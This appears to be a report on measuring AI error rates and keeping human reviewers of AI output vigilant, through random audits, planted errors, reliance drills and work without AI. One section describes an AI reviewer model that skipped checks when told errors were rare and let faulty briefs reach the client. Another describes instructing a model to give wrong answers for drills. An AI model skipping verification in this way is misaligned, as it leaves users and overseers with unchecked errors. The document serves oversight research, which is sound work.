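Further tests made the judges worse in three ways. One shifted all their scores upwards. Another gave them shared noise, which raised the correlation between their errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. The third made all the judges fail together on about 8% of the cases. The intervals still contained the true rate at least as often as guaranteed, and the method still needed fewer labels than the alternatives. The guarantee comes from the random audits, so the judges' faults affect only the number of labels needed.

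On three real datasets of chatbot answers, news articles and headlines, the method needed 15% to 21% fewer labels than the best alternative to produce an interval of the same width. The averages it estimated were between 52% and 62%, so the saving may differ for a workflow in which 2% or 10% of outputs are wrong.

Choosing cases by how much the judges disagreed worked markedly worse than choosing at random. Disagreement can help an auditor find errors, but Gao and colleagues show that what matters for estimating a rate is how unpredictable the human grade is. Judges can all agree on a case that people find hard to grade.

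### Errors that the auditors miss

These methods treat the auditors' grades as the truth. The 10% in the worked example is an estimate of the error rate the auditors would have found if they had graded all 10,000 drafts. If the auditors catch only 60% of wrong drafts and mark 2% of correct ones as wrong, the true error rate is 13.8%. More audits or a better judge would narrow the interval around 10% without correcting for the auditors' mistakes.

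The formula counts a judge's flag as a false alarm even when the judge has noticed a problem that the auditor did not. Suppose the judge flags a summary for leaving out that the applicant asked the interpreter four times to repeat a question, but the auditor follows the marking form and passes the summary. The difference is −1, which lowers the estimated error rate.

The team could send such disagreements to an adjudicator, who might side with the judge. This would recover some errors that the auditors missed, but not those the judge also missed. It would also make the reference labels depend on the judge, so a new judge that raised better objections would increase the measured error rate even if the drafts had not changed.

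Showing auditors the judge's verdict before they grade would probably make them agree with it more often. The formula would then give a narrower interval, although the grades might be no more accurate.

The correction also cannot detect when the auditors themselves start checking less carefully. Their missed errors would lower the corrected estimate, just as they lower the measured error rate in an ordinary audit.

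## How reviewers' scrutiny and skill change with use

Audits can correct an AI judge, but they can't show whether the auditors have become less careful. When reviewers gradually decline in the same way, more AI errors get into the final results. Reviewers may check fewer drafts properly, miss errors that have become rare, or lose the skill to recognise an error even when they look for one.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. A reviewer who reads every transcript catches 80% of these and marks 2% of the correct drafts as wrong. Her detection rate then drops to 50%. The table shows the routine figures that each cause of the drop would produce.

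| | Errors caught | Correct drafts marked wrong | Override rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 19 | 5.9% | Full |
| She properly checks only five drafts in eight | 25 | 12 | 3.7% | Falls by up to three eighths |
| She expects few errors and wants stronger evidence before marking one | 25 | 2 | 2.7% | Falls slightly, if at all |
| She is less able to recognise an error | 25 | 19 | 4.4% | Unchanged |

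The figure of 2 false alarms is based on the assumption that she can still tell good drafts from bad as well as before and has only become more reluctant to mark one. In all three cases, escapes rise from 10 to 25 per thousand while the override rate falls, as it also would if the AI system had improved. Reading time would show that she is checking fewer drafts, provided the software records how long she actually had the transcript open. Lost skill is harder to notice. She may even keep catching errors in the drafts after she can no longer write a sound summary herself, and no routine figure would show this until the tool broke down.

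### Rising approval of AI-written code

Some evidence that reviewers check less over time comes from programmers. AI coding agents submit code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person reviews before they enter a program. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025.

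A reviewer can approve a request, ask for changes or only comment. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Over all reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones. If every reviewer counts equally, it rose from 30.5% to 36.6%, an increase of 6.1 percentage points (roughly 4 to 9 allowing for chance). The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for 20%.

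The researchers also found a larger rise in approval, of 14.5 points, when they pooled the reviews and divided them into tenths by the reviewer's experience. Approval was 27.9% in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Frequent reviewers could distort such a comparison, since 173 people wrote about 74% of the reviews. If the tenths were based on each reviewer's raw count of reviews, only the most active people could appear in the last one, and the rise might reflect differences between reviewers rather than the effect of experience.

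That doesn't seem to have happened. The average is 29.3% over the first five tenths and 36.7% over the last five, close to the rates for the two halves of each reviewer's reviews, so the tenths probably mark positions within each reviewer's own series. The 14.5-point difference is larger mainly because it compares the two ends of the trend. The paired rise of 6.1 points is still the better summary, because it uses all the reviews and the most active reviewers can't dominate it.

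A change of this size can't be reliably detected in a single reviewer. The median reviewer wrote 17 reviews. Even if her true approval rate stayed at 33%, the difference in approval rate between the two halves of her reviews would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 23 points. The observed standard deviation across reviewers was 25 points. The study therefore provides evidence about the group, but a manager couldn't use the same split to identify which reviewers' approval rates have changed.

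Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between when a request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier halves to 13.5 in the later ones. That time includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

For comparison, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1% and the agents' rate was about 10 points higher. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient towards everyone. But this comparison uses monthly totals, and only 26 reviewers had enough data to be compared individually over time.

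### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code is usually good. They may have approved requests to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have become habituated, meaning a long run of uneventful reviews made them inspect less without deciding to.

The researchers think habituation under a growing workload best explains the rise in approvals, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who merely trusted the code more would have inspected it as closely as before. But the number of comments doesn't measure how closely a reviewer inspected the code. Many comments point out a problem, so someone who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to write. Better code would also raise approvals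 and reduce comments in the same reviewers.

The other checks are also inconclusive. The median size of the requests stayed the same, but changes of the same length can contain fewer faults. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date, but both increase together for any one person, so a statistical model can barely separate their effects.

Results for individual agents are also ambiguous. Approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot, while the changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be due to chance. Among people who reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by around 9 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. People may have carried a habit from one agent to the next, or the agents may all have improved, since each received updates in 2025.

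The study's main gap is that it did not measure code quality. If fewer of the agents' requests were faulty in the later months, reviewers were right to approve more of them. The study shows that approval rose with use, but not whether reviewers let more faults through.

### Signs of habituation in the wording of reviews

If reviewers were losing interest, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive. In September 2026, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for this in 10,104 inline comments in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and what share called for action. None of the four measures declined significantly with experience. The average comment also stayed at about 17.5 words, so the reviewers in the June study wrote fewer comments rather than shorter ones.

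Another test found that reviewers' comments changed over time. Software converted each comment into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared each person's earlier and later comments. The average distance between them was 0.444, compared with 0.330 after random shuffling. This may only mean that people reviewed different things. A programmer who worked on payments in February and search in June would write different comments in each month, however carefully she read the code.

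The researchers suggest using this distance to monitor habituation, but it would be a weak warning sign. A model that used such distances to guess whether five comments came from the later half of a person's comments had an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "later". The wording also seems to change too late to give a warning, because changes in approval tended to come before changes in how often comments referred to specific code, with little sign of the reverse.

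The September study is not an independent replication, because it has the same lead author and uses the same reviews. Its table of approval by tenths covers only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, yet every figure is within 0.6 points of the matching figure in the June table. Leaving out a quarter of the reviews would normally change the figures more than that, so the June table may also rest mainly on frequent reviewers. For human-written code, the June study reports a fall in approval, but the September study reports no clear trend.

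### When it makes sense to check less

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better AI system. Suppose a full comparison of a summary with its transcript takes 70 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Catching one error then takes about 15 hours of reading if 10% of drafts are wrong, and about 146 hours if 1% are. Officials could probably use much of that time better, for instance on long interviews conducted through an interpreter.

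*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI system made a confident prediction. The best policy in the study was to let the system decide those cases alone and give the uncertain ones to people. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, so someone can put in less effort and still trust the AI too little.

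The team would still have to audit a random sample of unreviewed cases, because a software update could cause the system to give wrong answers with high confidence.

Reviewers can wrongly conclude that a system has improved, because they see only the errors they catch. If a reviewer starts to skim and finds 50 errors in 1,000 drafts instead of the 80 she found at launch, the system will seem to make over a third fewer mistakes, which will seem a good reason to skim even more. She can't tell from her own experience whether the system has improved or she is missing more errors, so the evidence for trusting it more has to come from someone else's audit.

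### Why reliable AI makes vigilance expensive

People may also check less because checking is no longer worth the effort to them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an analysis by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which an employer has to pay more to keep people vigilant as an AI system becomes more reliable.

If an employer pays reviewers for each correct result, the payment needed to make careful checking worth their effort rises as the AI's error rate falls. Suppose that careful checking raises a reviewer's detection rate from 50% to 80%, and that she would want £3 per draft for the extra effort. With an AI error rate of 10%, careful checking prevents 3 wrong results in 100 drafts, so she gains from it only if she earns at least £100 per correct result, since 3% of £100 is £3. If the error rate falls to 1%,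 it prevents 3 wrong results in 1,000 drafts, and she has to earn at least £1,000 per correct result. Nearly all results are correct anyway, so the employer would pay close to that amount for every draft.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. When pay is proportional to the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month, might cost less, but the necessary pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the minimum pay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 10% to 1%, that logarithm doubles, while 1/p itself rises tenfold.

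The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. If an employer could fine the reviewer £1,000 for each escape, she would have the same reason to check carefully, and at a 1% AI error rate the fines would average only £2 per draft. But few people would accept a job on those terms, and heavy penalties give reviewers a reason to hide mistakes. Yin and colleagues instead suggest a bonus for catching planted errors, which are mistakes the employer deliberately puts into the work. The bonus depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than on how many the AI system makes.

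According to Wharton, a rational organisation might delay a better AI system, run it without human checks and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Wharton recommends AI systems whose strengths and weaknesses people can predict, because reviewers can then concentrate on the likely failures.

These models describe people who weigh effort against pay, but an asylum official on a fixed salary may check carefully because she cares about the applicant. Wharton states that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't prove it.

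### Missing errors because they are rare

Even a reviewer who wants to find errors and checks every draft may miss a larger share of them once they become rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the standard demonstration of this low-prevalence effect. People searched cluttered pictures for a target such as a tool. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a target.

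In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

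Other experiments disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, largely removed the effect by letting people correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more complex pictures and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. According to the review by Caruso and colleagues, feedback also matters, and without it people sometimes become more willing to report a rare target.

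The effect reduces the benefit of a better AI system but needn't cancel it. In the 2005 experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, so missed targets fell from 3.5% to 0.3% of all pictures. More errors escape review only if the share that people miss grows by a larger factor than the AI error rate falls. The greater danger is a faulty update that suddenly makes errors common again, because reviewers may need time to readjust.

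All these experiments used pictures, so the size of the effect could be quite different when reviewers check a summary for omissions. The override rate wouldn't reveal the effect, because that rate falls anyway when the AI system makes fewer errors.

### Doctors' detection rates after months with AI

Skills fade without practice, and someone who mostly approves AI output gets less practice at judging cases unaided. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

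In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in about the three months before the introduction to 22.4% of 648 in about the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

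The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, is observational, and the researchers list many limitations. They chose the days with AI at random, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain some of the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

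The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. The review's search found no direct evidence, other than this study, that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

The results with AI also raise a doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 examinations, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. If the patients were comparable and the software helped, we would expect a higher rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had lowered the unassisted rate used for comparison. But a simpler explanation could also be that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

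Even if exposure to AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time compared with their careers, which averaged nearly 28 years. They may instead have become used to the software's help and looked less thoroughly without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software. If the doctors were only checking less, the change might be reversible.

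A Norwegian trial weakly supports this possibility. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
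| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods, after adjustment for patient differences where these mattered. But for the experienced doctors, the interval is consistent with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the decline may disappear once people no longer have AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the loss of skill.

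### How much practice keeps a skill

*The Institutional Window* (2026) contains a mathematical model of skill loss. In its basic version, a person learns only from cases that she works on herself and in which the AI system fails. Her skill fades with every case that she leaves to the system. To keep her skill constant, she has to work on at least this share of cases:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI system's failure rate, φ is how much she learns from a failure, and γ is how much skill she loses per case left to the system. A more reliable system requires more deliberate practice. If she learns ten times as much from a failure as she loses from a case she leaves to the system, she has to work on 50% of cases when the failure rate is 10%, and on 91% when it is 1%.

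The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. In a variant of the model where they learn something, but less than from a failure, the paradox remains but can become very small. If they learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure, the necessary share rises only from about 15% to 17%. Nobody has measured these learning rates for people who review summaries, so the model is a reason to test their skill but doesn't show how much practice they need.

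### Confidence that exceeds accuracy

Reviewers may not notice if they are becoming less able to check the work. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants respectively. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%.

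Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, and the share of correct answers fell with difficulty, from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest. The study does not show that people became worse over time. On the hardest problem, confidence exceeded accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, which implies that about 82% thought their answer was right.

The gap is large, but the evidence for it is weak. The 47.8% corresponds to 11 correct answers from 23 people, which is compatible with a true rate from 29% to 67%. The survey put the confidence question only to people who had used ChatGPT for a problem, so the confidence and accuracy figures may cover different people. The participants were volunteers, some joined or left between waves, and the study had no comparison group without AI. The researchers call the results exploratory.

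The study gives the summary team a reason not to use reviewers' confidence in place of their detection rate. A reviewer could rate her confidence at 90% every month while the share of errors she catches falls.

### Data that would separate justified trust from complacency

To get the evidence missing from the code reviews, auditors could randomly sample requests from the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's work, and grade them for faults without seeing the dates or the decisions. If the share of faulty requests had fallen and reviewers still caught as large a share of the faults, their greater trust would be justified. If they caught a smaller share, they might have become complacent. By the earlier sample-size formula, auditors would need about 36 faulty requests from each period to detect a fall in the share caught from 80% to 50%. If one request in ten is faulty, they would have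 to grade about 360 requests from each period.

A lower detection rate can still be justified if reviewers have reduced their checks where errors are rare. Suppose 900 of the summary team's 1,000 drafts come from ordinary interviews and 100 from long ones with an interpreter, with the earlier error rates of 1% and 12%. Reviewers check 460 drafts and catch 80% of the errors in those. If they spread the checks evenly, about 13 of the 21 errors escape. If they check all the long interviews and 360 of the ordinary ones, about 8 or 9 escape. The second plan uses the same number of checks but takes more reading time because it includes more long interviews. The team therefore needs separate figures for each kind of interview.

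Researchers could test for trust in the author by hiding who wrote the work. They could give reviewers the same pull requests, labelled at random as written by a person or an AI agent, and repeat this some months later. If reviewers caught fewer faults under the AI label, and the gap had widened by the second round, better code couldn't be the reason, because the code would be identical.

The team needs to know how long reviewers actively read and how many cases are waiting to distinguish the effects of workload from those of habituation. If reviewers read less only in busy weeks, workload is the likelier cause. If reading time stays low after the backlog has cleared, habituation is more plausible. Looking at how reviewers respond to a bad update would also help, because those whose trust depends on the evidence should begin to check more when they hear that the AI's error rate has risen.

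To measure changes in reviewers' skill, the team has to test them without AI. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) defines a drift rate as the change in a person's unaided performance divided by the time between two tests. If reviewers find 80% of errors without AI in January and 74% in July, the rate is −1 percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida tested the measure only in a computer simulation, where performance is known. With real reviewers, reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 74% would take about 770 errors in each test. That is far more than one person could work through, so the team would have to pool the results of many reviewers to measure a drift this slow.

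## Testing reviewers directly: planted errors and work without AI

To measure a slow fall in reviewers' detection rate, a team needs hundreds of drafts that it knows to be wrong. Ordinary work doesn't supply them, because nobody knows which errors reviewers missed and a monthly audit finds only a few of them. The team can instead plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. It can also have people handle some cases without the AI system and see how well they do.

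*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for explicitly testing "reviewing power" instead of merely claiming that a human is in the loop. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally in charge but can't judge independently in practice. The reviewer may lack time, evidence, expertise or authority. A planted-error test can show that reviewers miss errors, but the team still has to find out which of these they lack.

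### Running a planted-error test

Someone outside the reviewing team, such as the auditor, chooses the errors. It is best to base them on real mistakes from past audits and to plant each type in roughly the proportion in which the AI system makes it. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong dates and 40% of omissions, and the AI makes equal numbers of each. Her true detection rate is 65%, but a test with only wrong dates would give a rate of 90%.

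The software then picks drafts at random, and the auditor plants one error in each. After confirming the original details against the transcript, she might change the year of an arrest or delete the sentence about the applicant's injuries. The altered drafts have to reach reviewers in the same layout and with the same delay as any other draft.

The test also needs drafts without errors, since a reviewer could catch every error by marking every draft as wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a study that scored both missed errors and needless doubt about AI-written plans and drafts. Participants judged faulty work more accurately than sound work, so a test with only faulty work would have overstated their accuracy.

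When the reviewer signs off on an altered draft, the software holds it so that nobody can use it yet. If the reviewer missed the planted error, the auditor restores the original wording. The auditor then releases the summary with the reviewer's other corrections intact. Soon afterwards, the reviewer sees the error next to the transcript lines that contradict it.

A catch should count only if the reviewer corrected the planted error itself. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. They missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.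 They therefore edited more than half of the faulty drafts but addressed the error in only about a third. The study seems to have had only about 20 participants, of whom 75% considered the AI drafts safe.

### How much a score shows

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Her observed detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%, so she could be mediocre or very good. If ten equally good reviewers took the same test, the best would typically catch about six more errors than the worst by luck alone. A pass mark of 12 would fail about 11% of reviewers whose true rate is 70% and pass 25% of those whose true rate is 50%.

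Pooled results are much more informative. If the ten reviewers together catch 140 of 200 planted errors, the interval for their catch rate runs from 63% to 76%. With an AI error rate of 5%, this implies that between 1.2% and 1.8% of drafts contain an error that gets past review. An audit of 200 final summaries would give a far wider range. But the narrower range is correct only if the AI error rate really is 5% and the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

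Small changes take a long time to detect, even with pooled results. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a fall in the pooled rate from 80% to 70% takes about 290 planted errors in each period. At 20 a month, each period would last more than a year. The team has to keep each reviewer's share of the tests constant throughout, because a change in shares may change the pooled rate even if no reviewer's performance has changed.

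### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations make such tests a routine part of risk management. They call someone over-reliant when she attempts to follow AI advice on a problem that she would solve more effectively on her own. A reliance drill deliberately makes the AI's advice worse to see whether she still follows it. Their main example is a hypothetical practice in which doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and the drill has five steps:

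1. Decide how to impair the AI. Any mistake that could harm a patient makes the draft worse than the doctor's own work, so the investigators choose a small but important medical error.
2. Assess the risk. The email system blocks sending during the drill, and a doctor with an urgent message can suspend it.
3. Run the drill. In perhaps one email in a thousand, the AI system receives an instruction to include wrong information. A doctor who tries to send that email is potentially over-reliant.
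4. Look for harm. The investigators check that nobody acted on the error, and they debrief the doctors so that they don't become too sceptical of AI.
5. Correct over-reliance. Doctors who missed the error hear about it immediately, and a training course may follow if many of them did.

A rate of one in a thousand barely disturbs the work but produces little evidence. At 2,000 drafts a month, the summary team would need ten months to collect 20 results for the whole office.

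Telling a model to mislead is a quicker way to plant errors than editing them in by hand. When given such an instruction, GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, gave a wrong answer to a question about a heart condition that it usually answers correctly. Someone still has to check that the model made the intended mistake and no others.

Like an ordinary log, a drill doesn't show what the person would have done without AI, so the team needs a second test to establish over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it.

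Hunter and colleagues outline a trial but present no results. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial would test whether drills reduce over-reliance, not whether drill scores predict how many real errors people miss. Nobody seems to have published a field trial of reliance drills since.

Laboratory studies with deliberate errors are common, but they measure different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several, including one on whether people accepted wrong predictions in a maze and another on whether they copied or corrected AI text. The study of patient messages in *npj Digital Medicine* is the closest to the email example.

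*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The system was right on the first ten mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40 (30%). Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Because the simulated system was wrong so often, the result may not apply to a system that is rarely wrong.

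In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, doctors did better with a natural error. An AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of six doctors removed the claim. With so few doctors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so this is only slight evidence that natural errors are easier to catch.

### Planted weapons at airports

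Airports have planted images of threats in live work for at least two decades. Security officers search X-ray images of passengers' bags for weapons and bombs, but real ones are so rare that officers get little practice and almost no feedback. Threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a threat into the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the officer whether she found it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this software. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who detect too few of the inserted threats must take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening.

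At the European airport in the study, officers detected 88% of the inserted threats on average. Fifty-one officers rated how realistic 600 of the images were. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the software had placed the threat badly, for instance so that it seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would put it there, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays but only 8% for bags.

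Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% detection rate probably overstates how well officers find real threats. Unrealistic images can explain only part of any gap, because even if officers had caught all of them, they would still have caught about 82% of the other images. But a convincing image may also be easier to find than a weapon an attacker has hidden carefully, and officers have seen too few real bombs to be sure what looks authentic.

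The test seems more useful for comparing people, because officers who detect more inserted threats also do better on a certification test. More frequent threats and regular feedback might also improve detection by countering the low-prevalence effect and motivating officers, but the study didn't measure either benefit.

For the summary team, the airport results suggest planting many of the errors in long, complicated cases, where they look more natural. Some should still go into short cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues advise airports to keep inserting some threats into trays, because officers might otherwise stop paying attention to trays.

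### An AI reviewer that received the wrong error rate

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, also planted errors, but the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Lijo stresses that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

Each draft was a brief with nine figures from three companies' financial reports, and either all the figures were correct or one was wrong. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

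In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the reviewer was told this rate, it looked up at least one line in all 40 reviews, and no errors got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. Under the instructions, skipping the check was sensible for anyone who believed the 3% rate, because the expected time lost by not checking was then only 18 minutes.

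A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 further reviews, the model described the figure as unverified but checked nothing.

Lijo's records of the lookups show that the problem was effort rather than skill. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure (20 out of 20). All 16 errors that got through, including those after the warning, were in reviews where it never looked up such a line. The summary team could likewise record whether a reviewer opened the transcript page that contradicts a planted error. Reviewers who open the right pages but miss more of the errors than before may be losing skill, while those who stop opening the pages are checking less.

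Detection also depended on the kind of error. Across tests that allowed one to nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of figures that belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of each of the other kinds. If a team changes its mix of planted errors, its detection rate could therefore change even if its reviewers haven't.

Lijo cautions that planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect errors. A planned comparison with natural errors failed because the drafting model made none in 140 briefs. The caution rests instead on *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), which tested five AI code reviewers. On a scale where 1 means finding every bug without false alarms, the best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on bugs from real projects.

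Much of that gap may have other causes. The code changes with planted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for those with real bugs, and scores fell sharply on longer changes. The answer key for the real bugs also treated the lines programmers changed in a fix as the location of the bug, although some of those edits only tidied the code, so the models may have lost marks for not flagging harmless lines. Kumar and colleagues' result is still a good reason to plant errors in full-length transcripts rather than short extracts.

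### Withholding the AI system

The team withholds the AI draft from a random share of cases to learn what reviewers can do alone. In those cases, the reviewer writes the summary from the transcript. An auditor later grades all the summaries without knowing which ones began as AI drafts. The difference between the error rates with and without AI drafts is the AI system's net effect on correctness.

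Combining this with planted errors lets the team measure over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it. Suppose the team takes 300 interviews in which the applicant reports injuries and randomly assigns each interview to one of three groups (the figures are invented).

| What the reviewer receives | Final summaries that mention the injuries |
|---|---|
| No draft | 85 of 100 |
| The normal AI draft | 95 of 100 |
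| A draft from which the auditor has deleted the injuries | 60 of 100 |

The reviewers missed 40 of the planted omissions, but they would have left out the injuries in about 15 of those cases anyway. The faulty draft accounts for the other 25. In the table, the normal draft also raises the number of sound summaries from 85 to 95.

The unaided group matters because people leave things out too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit that found six omissions in the AI drafts. Doctors who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes (58%). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, however, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below its baseline.

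Each person's work with AI can also be compared with their own work without it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival, once in a desert and once on the moon. They had AI help for only one of the two rankings. The researchers varied the order and which setting came with AI help, so that neither could explain a difference between the results with and without AI.

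The team should report the error rates with and without AI, as well as the difference between them. Suppose 2% of summaries are wrong with AI and 4% without it, and a year later the figures are 2% and 8%. The AI system's contribution has grown from 2 percentage points to 6, but only because people have become worse at working alone.

Instead of withholding single cases from the AI, an office can have AI-free days or weeks, which are easier to organise and give people practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, recommends unaided practice to keep skills current. But an AI-free week may happen to be unusually busy, just as a change in patients may explain part of the fall in the Polish endoscopy study. Reviewers may also put off difficult interviews until the AI is available again. It is safer to choose the days at random, have only half the team work without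 AI at a time, and assign cases centrally.

### What withholding costs, and when it is wrong

Grading takes most of the time in a comparison of work with and without AI. By the earlier calculation, telling an error rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,140 cases with AI and as many without. Home Office staff saved 23 minutes per transcript with the tool, so doing 1,140 without it would take about 440 extra hours. Grading all 2,280 summaries at 70 minutes each would take about 2,660 hours. A quicker way to track reviewers' skill is to have them summarise a few dozen old transcripts for which experts have already agreed on the important facts, though this won't measure the AI's contribution to current work.

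Detecting differences in working time also takes many cases. Lijo reanalysed an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI help allowed on a random selection of them. The experiment could reliably detect only changes in working time of about 25% or more, and detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks. These results apply only to the average effect, and the same data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

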